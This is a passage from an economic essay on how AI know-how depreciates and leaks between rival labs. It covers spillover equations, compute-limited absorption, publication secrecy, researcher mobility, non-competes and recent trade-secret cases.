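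Suppose a modeller uses that 25% as δ for both sides and also lets the follower copy 5 units. The leader's stock falls to 15. The follower's falls to 7.5 and then rises to 12.5, so the lead is 2.5 and the leader's position is worth 20. The model shows a loss of 20 when the actual loss was 10. Because the restraint coefficient a includes δ, the model also overstates a, which makes the race look more stable than it is.

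The most relevant depreciation estimate for AI is easy to misread in this way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models, such as its data, methods and pre-trained bases, depreciates at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 39–50%. They measured how fast a developer's lead over the other leading developers closes after a new release, so the figure describes the gap between stocks, K1 − K2, which can shrink through leakage or through the rivals' own research. It does not measure how much know-how the leader loses.

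Obsolescence can also come from an actor outside the model. If the model's two actors are OpenAI and Anthropic, a better method from Google reduces the value of both companies' know-how without changing either stock. A modeller can represent this by lowering the value of each unit or by adding Google as a third actor. Shrinking K would wrongly imply that the two companies could no longer do what they did before.

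In a two-actor model, δ should therefore probably be well below the 23–36% of Li and Hall's main estimates for software, computers and semiconductors, because those estimates include profit lost to obsolescence and imitation. Even the conventional 15% may be too high, since it also comes from work on private returns. δ might be close to zero for written methods that a company stores carefully, and higher for skills that only a few employees have.

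### How fast methods improve

How quickly a recipe becomes obsolete depends on how quickly methods improve, and researchers disagree about that partly because they have to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used families of models, such as Meta's LLaMA, to estimate how much extra compute increases capability, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Using the first LLaMA family, it estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell fivefold a year, with a 95% interval from twofold to tenfold. Using LLaMA 2, the estimate was fourfold, with an interval from no improvement to tenfold. The smaller the estimated effect of extra compute, the more of the past improvement is attributed to better methods.

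Estimates are much higher when they measure how much less compute later developers need to reach a capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, estimates that the required compute falls roughly 16- to 60-fold each year. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute.

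A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. That is a good reason not to read the 60-fold figure as progress in the best methods. But the higher figure can still help predict how soon others will match an inefficient leader, since they can do so with less compute than the leader used.

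A deeper problem is that the transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale. It rose from 6.3 to 26 times as compute rose thirtyfold, roughly doubling with each fivefold increase in compute, which is about how much frontier compute grows in a year. If the pattern continued at larger scales, a company that never changed its transformer would seem to double its efficiency every year relative to the older design, while making no progress relative to the transformer itself.

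Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of progress can be exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another. Most of the other innovations they tested had small benefits that did not change with scale, and their combined gain was less than tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that progress might be faster at large scales, but it had too little data to test this and assumes the same rate at all scales.

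Know-how therefore doesn't become obsolete at the same rate for every company. A company still using the older design would be further behind its competitors if it trained at a larger scale. Part of the apparent growth in know-how is actually growth in compute, which a rival cannot copy from a paper.

### Whether past knowledge helps new research

The perpetual inventory rule gives a dollar of research the same effect whatever the company already knows. In a footnote, Griliches mentioned an alternative in which new knowledge depends on both current effort and the existing stock. The economist Charles Jones gave this idea an influential form in 1995. In the notation used here, and leaving out forgetting, it reads:

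dK/dt = b·R^p·K^φ

K now measures what research has achieved, such as the efficiency of the best methods, and b is a constant. The exponent p is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as when a good method for small experiments speeds up the search for other methods. It is negative if they make new ones harder, perhaps because researchers found the easy ideas first, and zero if the two effects cancel out.

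Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of knowledge, b·R^p·K^(φ−1). With φ below 1, this rate can stay constant only if effort keeps growing, and it then settles at

g = p·n/(1 − φ)

The growth rates of effort and efficiency therefore give a rough value for φ. Suppose AI research effort triples every year and p is 1. If efficiency also triples, φ is zero. If efficiency rises tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, φ is about 0.5. Epoch AI's 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold gives a φ of about −0.6 to 0.7, so even the sign is uncertain. If p is 0.5, the range is 0.2 to 0.9, and past knowledge would help in every case. These calculations assume steady growth. They also treat all measured efficiency gains as discoveries, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

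The value of p may matter more as AI systems take over research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers might not speed up progress without limit. People or systems still have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In Jones's equation, this would appear as a low p, or one that falls as the number of researchers grows.

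A negative φ slows a leader down much as depreciation does, even though the leader forgets nothing. With a positive φ, the leader's existing stock speeds up its further growth, which can help the leader stay ahead. A positive φ also makes leaks more valuable to the follower, since a leaked method adds to the follower's stock and makes its later research more productive.

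## Spillovers: three ways to write a leak

The perpetual inventory rule, dK/dt = R − δ·K, covers only the know-how a company pays to discover. A model with leaks needs another term for know-how that comes from a rival. Economists have made that term depend on the rival's current research, on everything the rival already knows, or on how far the rival is ahead. All three versions can give the same figure for this year's leak and very different figures a few years later.

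### What counts as a spillover

A spillover is know-how that reaches a rival without full payment to the one who produced it. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1991) kept the term "true spillovers" for ideas that one research team borrows from another's results, and complained that economists often confuse these with goods sold for less than they are worth. Computer makers, for example, improved their machines enormously, but competition kept them from charging for the whole improvement. The industries that bought computers gained from the low price without learning how to build better computers themselves. By this definition, an AI company receives a spillover if its engineers work out from an improved chip how to design their own, but not if it just buys the chip cheaply.

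A spillover can involve payment, as long as the producer of the know-how doesn't get its full value. When a company hires a rival's researcher at a high salary, it pays the researcher, not the rival that funded the experiments.

Independent rediscovery is harder to rule out. Two companies may arrive at the same method because they have the same problem and have read the same papers, and the second then looks like a copier even though nothing has passed between them. Nobody can directly observe whether the second company would have found the method just as soon if the first had never worked on it. Comparing AI companies may not help either, because they all have access to the same open literature. Griliches pointed out that if all the firms in an industry draw on the same pool of knowledge, comparing them can't show what the pool contributes.

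A rival's research can also do harm by winning customers away, even when no know-how is transferred. Economists call this business stealing. In the earlier formula for the value of a side's position, W1 = u·K1 + v·(K1 − K2), business stealing is the fall in W1 when side 2's own research raises K2, whereas a spillover to side 1 raises K1. One product launch can have both effects. If OpenAI releases a better model, Anthropic may lose customers to it and also learn something from it.

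### Three equations

Here are the three forms for side 1. Side 2's equations are the same with the numbers exchanged.

Flow spillover: dK1/dt = R1 + β·R2 − δ·K1

Stock spillover: dK1/dt = R1 + θ·K2 − δ·K1

Catch-up: dK1/dt = R1 + σ·(K2 − K1) − δ·K1, if side 2 is ahead

The flow spillover β is the share of the rival's current research effort that adds to one's own stock. Michael Spence used this form in a 1984 paper on how leakage affects the motive to do research. The stock spillover θ is the amount added to one's own stock each year per unit of the rival's whole stock. The catch-up rate σ is the yearly rate at which leakage closes the gap, and a side that is level or ahead receives nothing.

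As before, the leader has 20 units of know-how and the follower has 10. If the leader's research produces 5 units a year, and β is 0.4, θ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the follower receives 2 units a year under all three forms. The table shows how the leak changes in other situations.

| Situation | Flow | Stock | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has 20, follower has 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The leader stops all research | 0 | 2 | 2 |
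| The follower draws level at 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The leader has 40, follower still has 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A modeller therefore can't tell from one year's figures which form is right, and can distinguish the forms only when the leader's effort or the gap changes.

The forms also give different answers for how far a company can get by copying alone. Suppose both companies forget 5% of their know-how a year, the leader does just enough research to stay at 20 units, and the follower does none. The follower ends up with β·K2, or 8 units, in the flow form; σ·K2/(σ + δ), or 16, in the catch-up form; and θ·K2/δ, or 40, in the stock form. A copier can't know twice as much as its only source, so the stock form is wrong for plain copying over long periods. It makes sense only if the rival's know-how keeps helping the follower discover new things, much as a company's own past knowledge does when φ is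 positive.

Empirical economists measure a rival's stock with a pool that Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, set out how it works. They list the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 technology classes and calculate how closely two firms' lists match:

closeness = (T1·T2) / (|T1|·|T2|)

T1 and T2 are the two lists, the numerator adds up the products of matching shares, and the denominator scales the result so that identical lists score 1. The pool available to a firm is the sum of all other firms' research stocks, each multiplied by its closeness. If one company has half its patents in language software and half in chip design, and another has all of them in language software, their closeness is 0.71. The closeness between the second company and a pure chip designer is zero. Zero is too low if research in one field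 is useful in the other, so Lucking and colleagues also use a measure that treats two classes as partly matching when the same firms often patent in both.

How the pool enters the equations matters as well. Griliches described the weight on another industry's knowledge as the fraction of it that the borrower effectively uses. If company 1 can use all its own know-how and a share w of its rival's, its usable stock is U1 = K1 + w·K2. When both companies' own stocks follow the perpetual inventory rule with the same δ, this gives

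dU1/dt = R1 + w·R2 − δ·U1

which is the flow form with β equal to w. Borrowing a fixed fraction of everything a rival knows therefore comes to the same thing as receiving that fraction of its research as it happens. The stock form makes the stronger assumption that the rival's whole stock adds something new every year.

The catch-up form comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They suggested that better-educated American farmers took up new techniques earlier because education helps people tell promising ideas from poor ones, though they conceded that some farmers may have been both educated and progressive simply because they came from prosperous families. In their model, technology in practice improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the frontier, the best available knowledge. The constant of proportionality,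 σ in the notation used here, rises with education. The gap closes if the frontier stands still. If the frontier grows at a rate λ, practice eventually grows at the same rate but remains at σ/(σ + λ) of the frontier level.

With σ at 1 and a frontier that grows 5% a year, a follower that relies entirely on leaks settles at 95% of the frontier, about twelve months behind. If the frontier triples every year, as in the earlier example of AI research effort, the follower settles at 48% of the frontier but only about eight months behind. In a fast-moving field, a follower can therefore have a short lag and still have a large gap in know-how. But Nelson and Phelps assume that the frontier advances on its own. In a race, the frontier is the rival's stock, and the rival may change its effort when the follower gets close.

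### Papers, hired teams and released models

The flow form fits conference papers best, because a paper reports fairly recent work, every company can read it on the same day, and it adds to each reader's knowledge only once. β then combines how much of its research a company publishes with how much of that its rivals can use. If the company stops publishing, the leak stops, although readers keep what they have learned. The leader also learns from the follower's papers, so the flow continues after the two reach the same level. Catch-up better describes a newcomer with years of unread papers, until it has read them, because how much it can learn depends on the size of that backlog.

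People who change jobs bring what they learned over several years, including which experiments failed. How much they bring depends more on what their old employer knows than on what it spent this year, which is a reason to use the stock form. Suppose a company hires enough people each year to learn a tenth of its rival's know-how, so θ is 0.1 in the first year. Later hires will know many of the same things, so after several years the company already knows much of what they bring. The stock form then overstates the leak, unless the hires come from different teams or the rival has learned a lot since. This leak doesn't stop at parity either, because two companies with equally large stocks can know different things.

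What a company can learn from a released model depends mainly on how good its own model is. A company with a worse model can study the new one or train on its outputs, while a company with a better one has little to gain. This is close to the catch-up form, which assumes that the leader already knows everything the follower knows, so copying stops once their stocks of knowledge are equal. But a company that is ahead overall may still learn from a rival's model that is better at programming or cheaper to run, and the catch-up form leaves that out.

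A modeller could put all three terms into one equation, but would then have to avoid counting a method twice when it arrives first in a paper and later with a new employee.

### What economists have measured

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what seems to have been the first systematic study of how fast industrial know-how leaks, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Both kinds of information are useful to a rival, since a competitor's decision to spend money on an approach hints that it is worth trying.

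These figures are times, so under strong assumptions they give a rough value for σ, but not for β or θ, which are shares. If every piece of know-how eventually leaks and has the same chance of leaking each month, the average wait is 1/σ. A wait of 12 months means a σ of 1 per year, and 18 months means 0.67. But a rival that has the information may not be able to use it yet, so gaps probably closed more slowly than these rates imply. AI companies also work on much shorter cycles than most manufacturers did in the 1980s, so there is no reason to apply the numbers to them unchanged.

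*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams and Clemmons, 2013) suggests that science spreads far more slowly. Adams and Clemmons measured the time between a scientific paper's publication and its citation by later papers, and found an average lag of six years in data from 1981 to 1999. The lag was longer for complex papers and older fields, and shorter for larger teams. They found no evidence that scientists delayed on purpose.

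The six years and Mansfield's one year measure different things, though. A researcher who cites the 2017 transformer paper in 2026 adds a nine-year lag to the average, but may have known the method since the week it came out. Citation lags reflect how long an idea stays in use as well as how long it takes to reach researchers, so they are more useful for comparing fields than for setting σ.

Business stealing makes it hard to measure how much knowledge leaks, as opposed to how fast. A rival's research can raise a firm's value when the firm learns from it, or lower that value when the rival takes its customers, so a study that measures only the net effect may find nothing. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by using American firms' patents to identify which firms use similar technology and their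 sales to identify which serve the same markets. Firms that patent in the same classes but sell to different customers can learn from each other without competing, while firms that sell similar products made in different ways compete without learning much from each other.

Firms in the same field might also increase their research at the same time because the field has become promising, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which change some firms' research costs for reasons unrelated to new opportunities. They concluded that technology spillovers clearly outweigh business stealing. The gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms' research had lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches, where fewer other firms could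 use the results.

Lucking and colleagues repeated the earlier study with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated that additional research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm, a ratio of about four, up from three. A firm's productivity tended to be higher when its technological neighbours did more research. Research by product-market rivals lowered a firm's market value but had almost no relation to its productivity, as one would expect if business stealing shifts customers between firms without spreading know-how.

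In the tax-incentive version of their estimate, however, the link between technology spillovers and market value fell by two thirds, while the link with product-market rivalry hardly changed. Much of the apparent learning from neighbours may therefore have been a common response to good news about the field. AI has had a lot of good news since 2022, so companies that improve together aren't necessarily learning from each other.

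Older case studies report similar results. Griliches cites work by Mansfield and his students on 17 industrial innovations, which found a median return of 56% to society and 25% to the innovator. He also cites the usual objection that researchers pick successful inventions for such studies.

The method of Bloom and colleagues would be hard to repeat on the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar technology and sell to many of the same customers, which leaves little variation for separating the two effects. Because the companies are secretive, patents are also a poor guide to how similar their technologies are. The broader result, that a large part of the benefit of research goes to others, probably applies to AI, but the fourfold ratio is an average across American industry and may be far off for any one sector.

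### Research as the price of learning

A leak helps only those who can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and suggested that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they had argued that firms do research partly to gain this ability, so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

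In the flow form, their idea means multiplying the leak by a factor α that lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the firm's own research:

dK1/dt = R1 + α(R1)·β·R2 − δ·K1

Suppose the rival's research would yield 2 units a year to a firm that could absorb all of it, and the follower absorbs a share α = R1/(R1 + 3). A follower whose own research produces 3 units a year absorbs half the leak and gains 4 units in total, before forgetting. If it doubles its research to 6 units, it absorbs two thirds and gains 7.3. A follower that does no research gains nothing, so the copier that ended up with 8 units in the flow form would end up with none.

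On this view, hearing a leak is not enough to benefit from it. Spillovers can therefore encourage research as well as discourage it, since a firm has more reason to build up its own knowledge when there is more to learn from others. Aghion and Jaravel argue in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that the same mechanism affects whether countries converge or diverge.

The statistical evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. Adams and Clemmons found shorter citation lags where firms did more research. Lucking and colleagues found that a 10% larger pool of neighbours' research was associated with a 12.5% higher ratio of research to sales. Both patterns could also appear because firms invest more in fields that are moving quickly anyway.

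In AI, absorptive capacity includes compute as well as skill. A paper describes a method that worked with one company's data, network and model size. Another company has to find out whether it works with its own, which usually means training a series of smaller models with and without the change. A company short of chips may therefore be unable to tell which published methods would work for it, even if it reads every paper. Compute for these experiments determines how much know-how a company acquires from a leak. It is separate from the compute for the final training run, which determines how much the company benefits from that know-how.

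### The same leak with different compute

In this example, one follower has 1,000 units of compute a year and another has 100. Both read about the same five methods. Each method takes 10 units of compute to test and adapt, and raises algorithmic efficiency by 20% once it works. In the first year, each company sets aside a tenth of its compute for testing and adapting the methods. The last row shows each company's compute in the second year, multiplied by its gain in efficiency. The final column shows the smaller company's figures if it has hired people who already know the right settings, so that each method takes only 2 units to adapt.

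| | Large follower | Small follower | Small follower with hired team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available for tests | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Methods adapted in the first year | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gain in efficiency | 2.49 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| Effective compute in the second year | 2,488 | 120 | 249 |

The large follower started with ten times the effective compute of the small one and now has about 21 times as much, although both received the same information. With the hired team, the ratio stays at ten. A company with little compute may therefore gain more from hiring than from reading, because experienced people save it experiments that it doesn't have the compute to run.

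The small follower could instead spend half its first-year compute on tests and adapt all five methods. If it ran the tests first, it would benefit within the year, because the remaining 50 units would do the work of 124, compared with 108 if it adapted only one method. But if the leader publishes five new methods every year, the small follower has to spend half its compute on tests every year to keep up, while the large one spends 5%. This may partly explain why Z.ai, with far less compute than OpenAI, spent only a slightly larger share of its research compute on final training runs.

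The result depends on how much compute a test takes. If a method could be tested with 1 unit, both followers could adapt all five, and compute would limit only how well they could use them. Small tests take little compute but can mislead about methods that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. For such methods, restrictions on chip exports could slow learning from leaks as well as training. A single catch-up rate σ for all followers would hide this effect of compute on learning, because the large follower in the example absorbed the whole leak in a year and the small one absorbed a fifth of it.

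## Publication and researchers changing employers

Researchers pass know-how directly to other groups by publishing papers and by changing jobs. A paper is available to every company at once, but it contains only what its authors could write down and their employer let them publish. Researchers who change jobs bring much of what papers leave out, but only to their new employer.

### What a paper contains

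A good machine-learning paper describes a method, gives evidence that it works and often shows how its benefit changes with scale. The results on scale can be more useful than the method. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, and their model Chinchilla then outperformed one four times its size that had used the same compute. Readers could use this result without repeating the experiments. The paper also corrected earlier advice from OpenAI that had led developers to train models too large for their data, which shows that papers can spread mistakes too.

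Papers usually leave out the exact training data, most of the failed runs and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. These omissions can make results hard to reproduce. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described British laboratories' attempts to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Software should be easier to reproduce than a laser, but companies have different hardware and must adapt their training programs to it.

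OpenAI's language model GPT-3, described in a 2020 paper, gives some idea of how valuable the missing information is. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to reproduce GPT-3 but ended up with a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, while Meta built a model the same size as GPT-3. Case studies of nine GPT-3-like models from 2022 estimated how much time each kind of information saved developers, or would have saved them.

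| Information | Follower | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

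These figures are informed guesses with wide intervals, but they suggest that the same code would have been worth about four times as much to the volunteers as to Meta. In the earlier example of two followers reading about five methods, the stronger one gained more because it had the compute to test them. Code can instead help the weaker follower more, because it replaces engineering skill that a strong company already has.

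### From open papers to withheld details

When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, they gave the design, training settings and code. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper still listed the learning rates and batch sizes for eight model sizes, and each dataset's share of the training mix, but OpenAI did not release the weights or training code. Nearly all the papers in the 2022 case studies also gave the training settings, but five of the nine developers withheld their training code and only EleutherAI released its full dataset.

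OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Its technical report gave no model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. But OpenAI did report that it had accurately predicted the model's final training score from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Competitors could conclude from this that large runs were a safer investment than they looked, although they didn't learn how to carry one out.

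DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later tightened its publication rules too. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. A DeepMind researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

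An embargo reduces the leak more when the field is growing faster. In the flow form of the spillover equation, a six-month embargo makes rivals learn from the research effort of half a year ago. If effort triples every year, that is 58% of today's effort, so the leak shrinks by 42%. In an industry where effort grows 5% a year, the same embargo would shrink it by less than 3%. DeepMind's embargo covers only some papers, so its effect is smaller than this calculation implies.

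Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model described the design in detail and put the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million. Its paper on the reasoning model R1 included a section on two failed approaches, the kind of information companies find easiest to keep secret. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded that paper from 22 pages to 86. It has also released some of the low-level software it uses to run its chips efficiently. But DeepSeek has not published its training data, and its cost figure for V3 excludes the earlier experiments.

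A follower that publishes more than the leader can fall further behind. Suppose the leader's research produces 5 units of know-how a year and the follower's produces 3. If 40% of each one's research leaks to the other, the leader gains 6.2 units a year and the follower 5, before subtracting what each forgets, so the lead grows by 1.2. If 20% of the leader's research leaks but 60% of the follower's does, the leader gains 6.8 and the follower 4. The lead then grows by 2.8 units a year, compared with 2 if nothing leaked. American companies also have more compute to test what they read in Chinese papers.

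### The news that something works

A company can withhold every detail of a method and still reveal that it works. That alone can change what its rivals do.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain approach is sound. If it is, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. An attempt costs 1 unit, and success is worth 60. The first attempt is worth making, because its expected value is 0.2 × 0.1 × 60, or 1.2 units. But each failure makes the company more doubtful, and after three it puts the chance that the approach is sound at 15%. A fourth attempt would bring in only 0.9 units on average, so the company gives up. If the approach is sound, a company that stops after three attempts has a 73% chance of missing it.

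If a rival releases a product that could only have come from this approach, the company knows that the approach is sound, so each attempt is worth 6 units. It keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average. The rival's product may reduce the value of success, but that value would have to fall from 60 to below 10 before giving up made sense.

OpenAI's release of o1 probably had this effect on its competitors. A company that wants to sell what it has discovered can hardly avoid this kind of leak, but it can delay the leak by using the discovery internally first.

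### What a researcher may take along

Papers leave out tacit skill, which moves mainly with the people who have it. A team that moves together can bring more than its members would separately, because each of them knows only part of how a system works. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Nolan reports that two other AlphaFold researchers followed shortly afterwards.

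The law treats a researcher's skill differently from an employer's secrets. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a guide by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In the firm's view, the weights of leading models and the proprietary methods used to train them easily qualify as trade secrets. A record of failed experiments can qualify too.

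Trade secret law does not protect general skill and experience, and a rival that discovers the same method independently does not violate it. Federal law also stops courts from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may not take a file of training settings, but may use the judgement gained from years of choosing such settings. Trade secrets and general experience are hard to separate in practice, because someone who has watched an approach fail can steer a new employer away from it without mentioning the failure.

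Employers can try to keep departing researchers from taking know-how to competitors with a non-compete clause, which bars a person from working for competitors for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts did enforce them, because engineers in California could change employers freely and take their knowledge with them. But the two regions also differed in many other ways.

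Patents give some evidence on whether engineers carry knowledge from one employer to another. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999) took important semiconductor patents and compared the locations of later patents that cited them with the locations of similar patents that did not. Patents from Silicon Valley were especially likely to cite other local patents, which was not true of many other regions. Almeida and Kogut then traced the careers of patent holders and found that moves between local firms helped explain the difference. Citations are an indirect measure of learning, because they show only that an inventor, a lawyer or a patent examiner saw a connection.

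Michigan provided a better test of the clauses themselves when it repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) compared its inventors with those in states that kept their bans, before and after the change. Job moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialities or skills specific to their firm. In later work, Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, found that the change also drove inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes. A state that tries to keep knowledge inside its companies may therefore lose some of it to other states.

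The Michigan study measures job moves, not knowledge, so only the two findings together suggest that banning non-competes speeds up leaks. The effect probably depends on which firm is hiring. In a 2003 study of engineers who moved from American to foreign firms, Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu found that hiring firms learned more when the newcomer's expertise was far from their own. If AI works the same way, a move between OpenAI and Anthropic may transfer less knowledge than a move from either to a new company.

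OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in California, but DeepMind is based in London, where non-competes can be enforceable. DeepMind uses non-competes of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web (2026). If software efficiency doubles every six to eight months, as estimated, a researcher who sits out a year misses one and a half to two doublings. The specific settings they know may be out of date by then, but their judgement about how to run experiments should hold up better.

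### The contest for AI researchers

Meta started the most expensive round of hiring in AI so far. In July 2025 it offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new Superintelligence Labs, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that some offers exceeded $1 billion. They also describe Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI as a way to hire its head, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff.

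Money did not always keep people for long. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, joined Meta in late 2025. Tulloch was already leaving in September 2026, having waited only for Meta's new models to launch (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta by August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Someone with such a career can compare how several competitors work, which a reader could not do from any single company's papers.

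Nolan reports the broadest figures, which come from the British company Zeki Data. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve of these people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind.

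These numbers show where people went but don't measure how much useful know-how they brought. People clearly move between these companies often, though, so no company can rely on a method staying secret just because it has stopped publishing.

Secrecy may even push researchers to leave. DeepMind's hiring position worsened while it was tightening its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. If so, an embargo that keeps know-how out of papers causes some of it to leave with departing staff instead. The only evidence for this is that the two changes happened at the same time. Staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned rivals' pay offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

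### Lawsuits and copied files

Companies that lose staff increasingly go to court, but several employees leaving around the same time is weak evidence of theft. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

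The second version of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. Judge Lin dismissed it in June, this time for good. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that treating this as an attempt to obtain secrets would expose every employer to lawsuits. OpenAI says Li never worked there. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, an FBI investigation and xAI's separate suit against Li were still open in June. Li denies wrongdoing.

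Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over designs for devices, not AI methods. It accuses OpenAI of hiring Apple employees to get at Apple's technology. OpenAI denies this and filed counterclaims on 27 November, saying that Apple had rehired a man who took confidential plans with him after six months at OpenAI. Apple denies using him to obtain those plans, and the case continues. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's count, 400 people have moved to it from Apple. With that many moves, it would be hard to trace any one idea to any one person.

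Cases are easier to prosecute when someone copies files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential documents in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge dismissed the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

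On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It is unclear whether this theft helped any competitor. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But known cases are a poor guide to how much insiders steal, because someone who copies files carefully and uses them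 quietly may never be caught.

### Movement between the United States and China

American companies have long drawn on researchers from China. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States. This limits how much know-how Chinese researchers take back to China, but those who do return can be very experienced. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year.

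China has also become much less dependent on returning researchers. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and estimated where the top fifth worked. China's share rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Papers at one conference are an imperfect measure of talent, particularly now that companies publish less.

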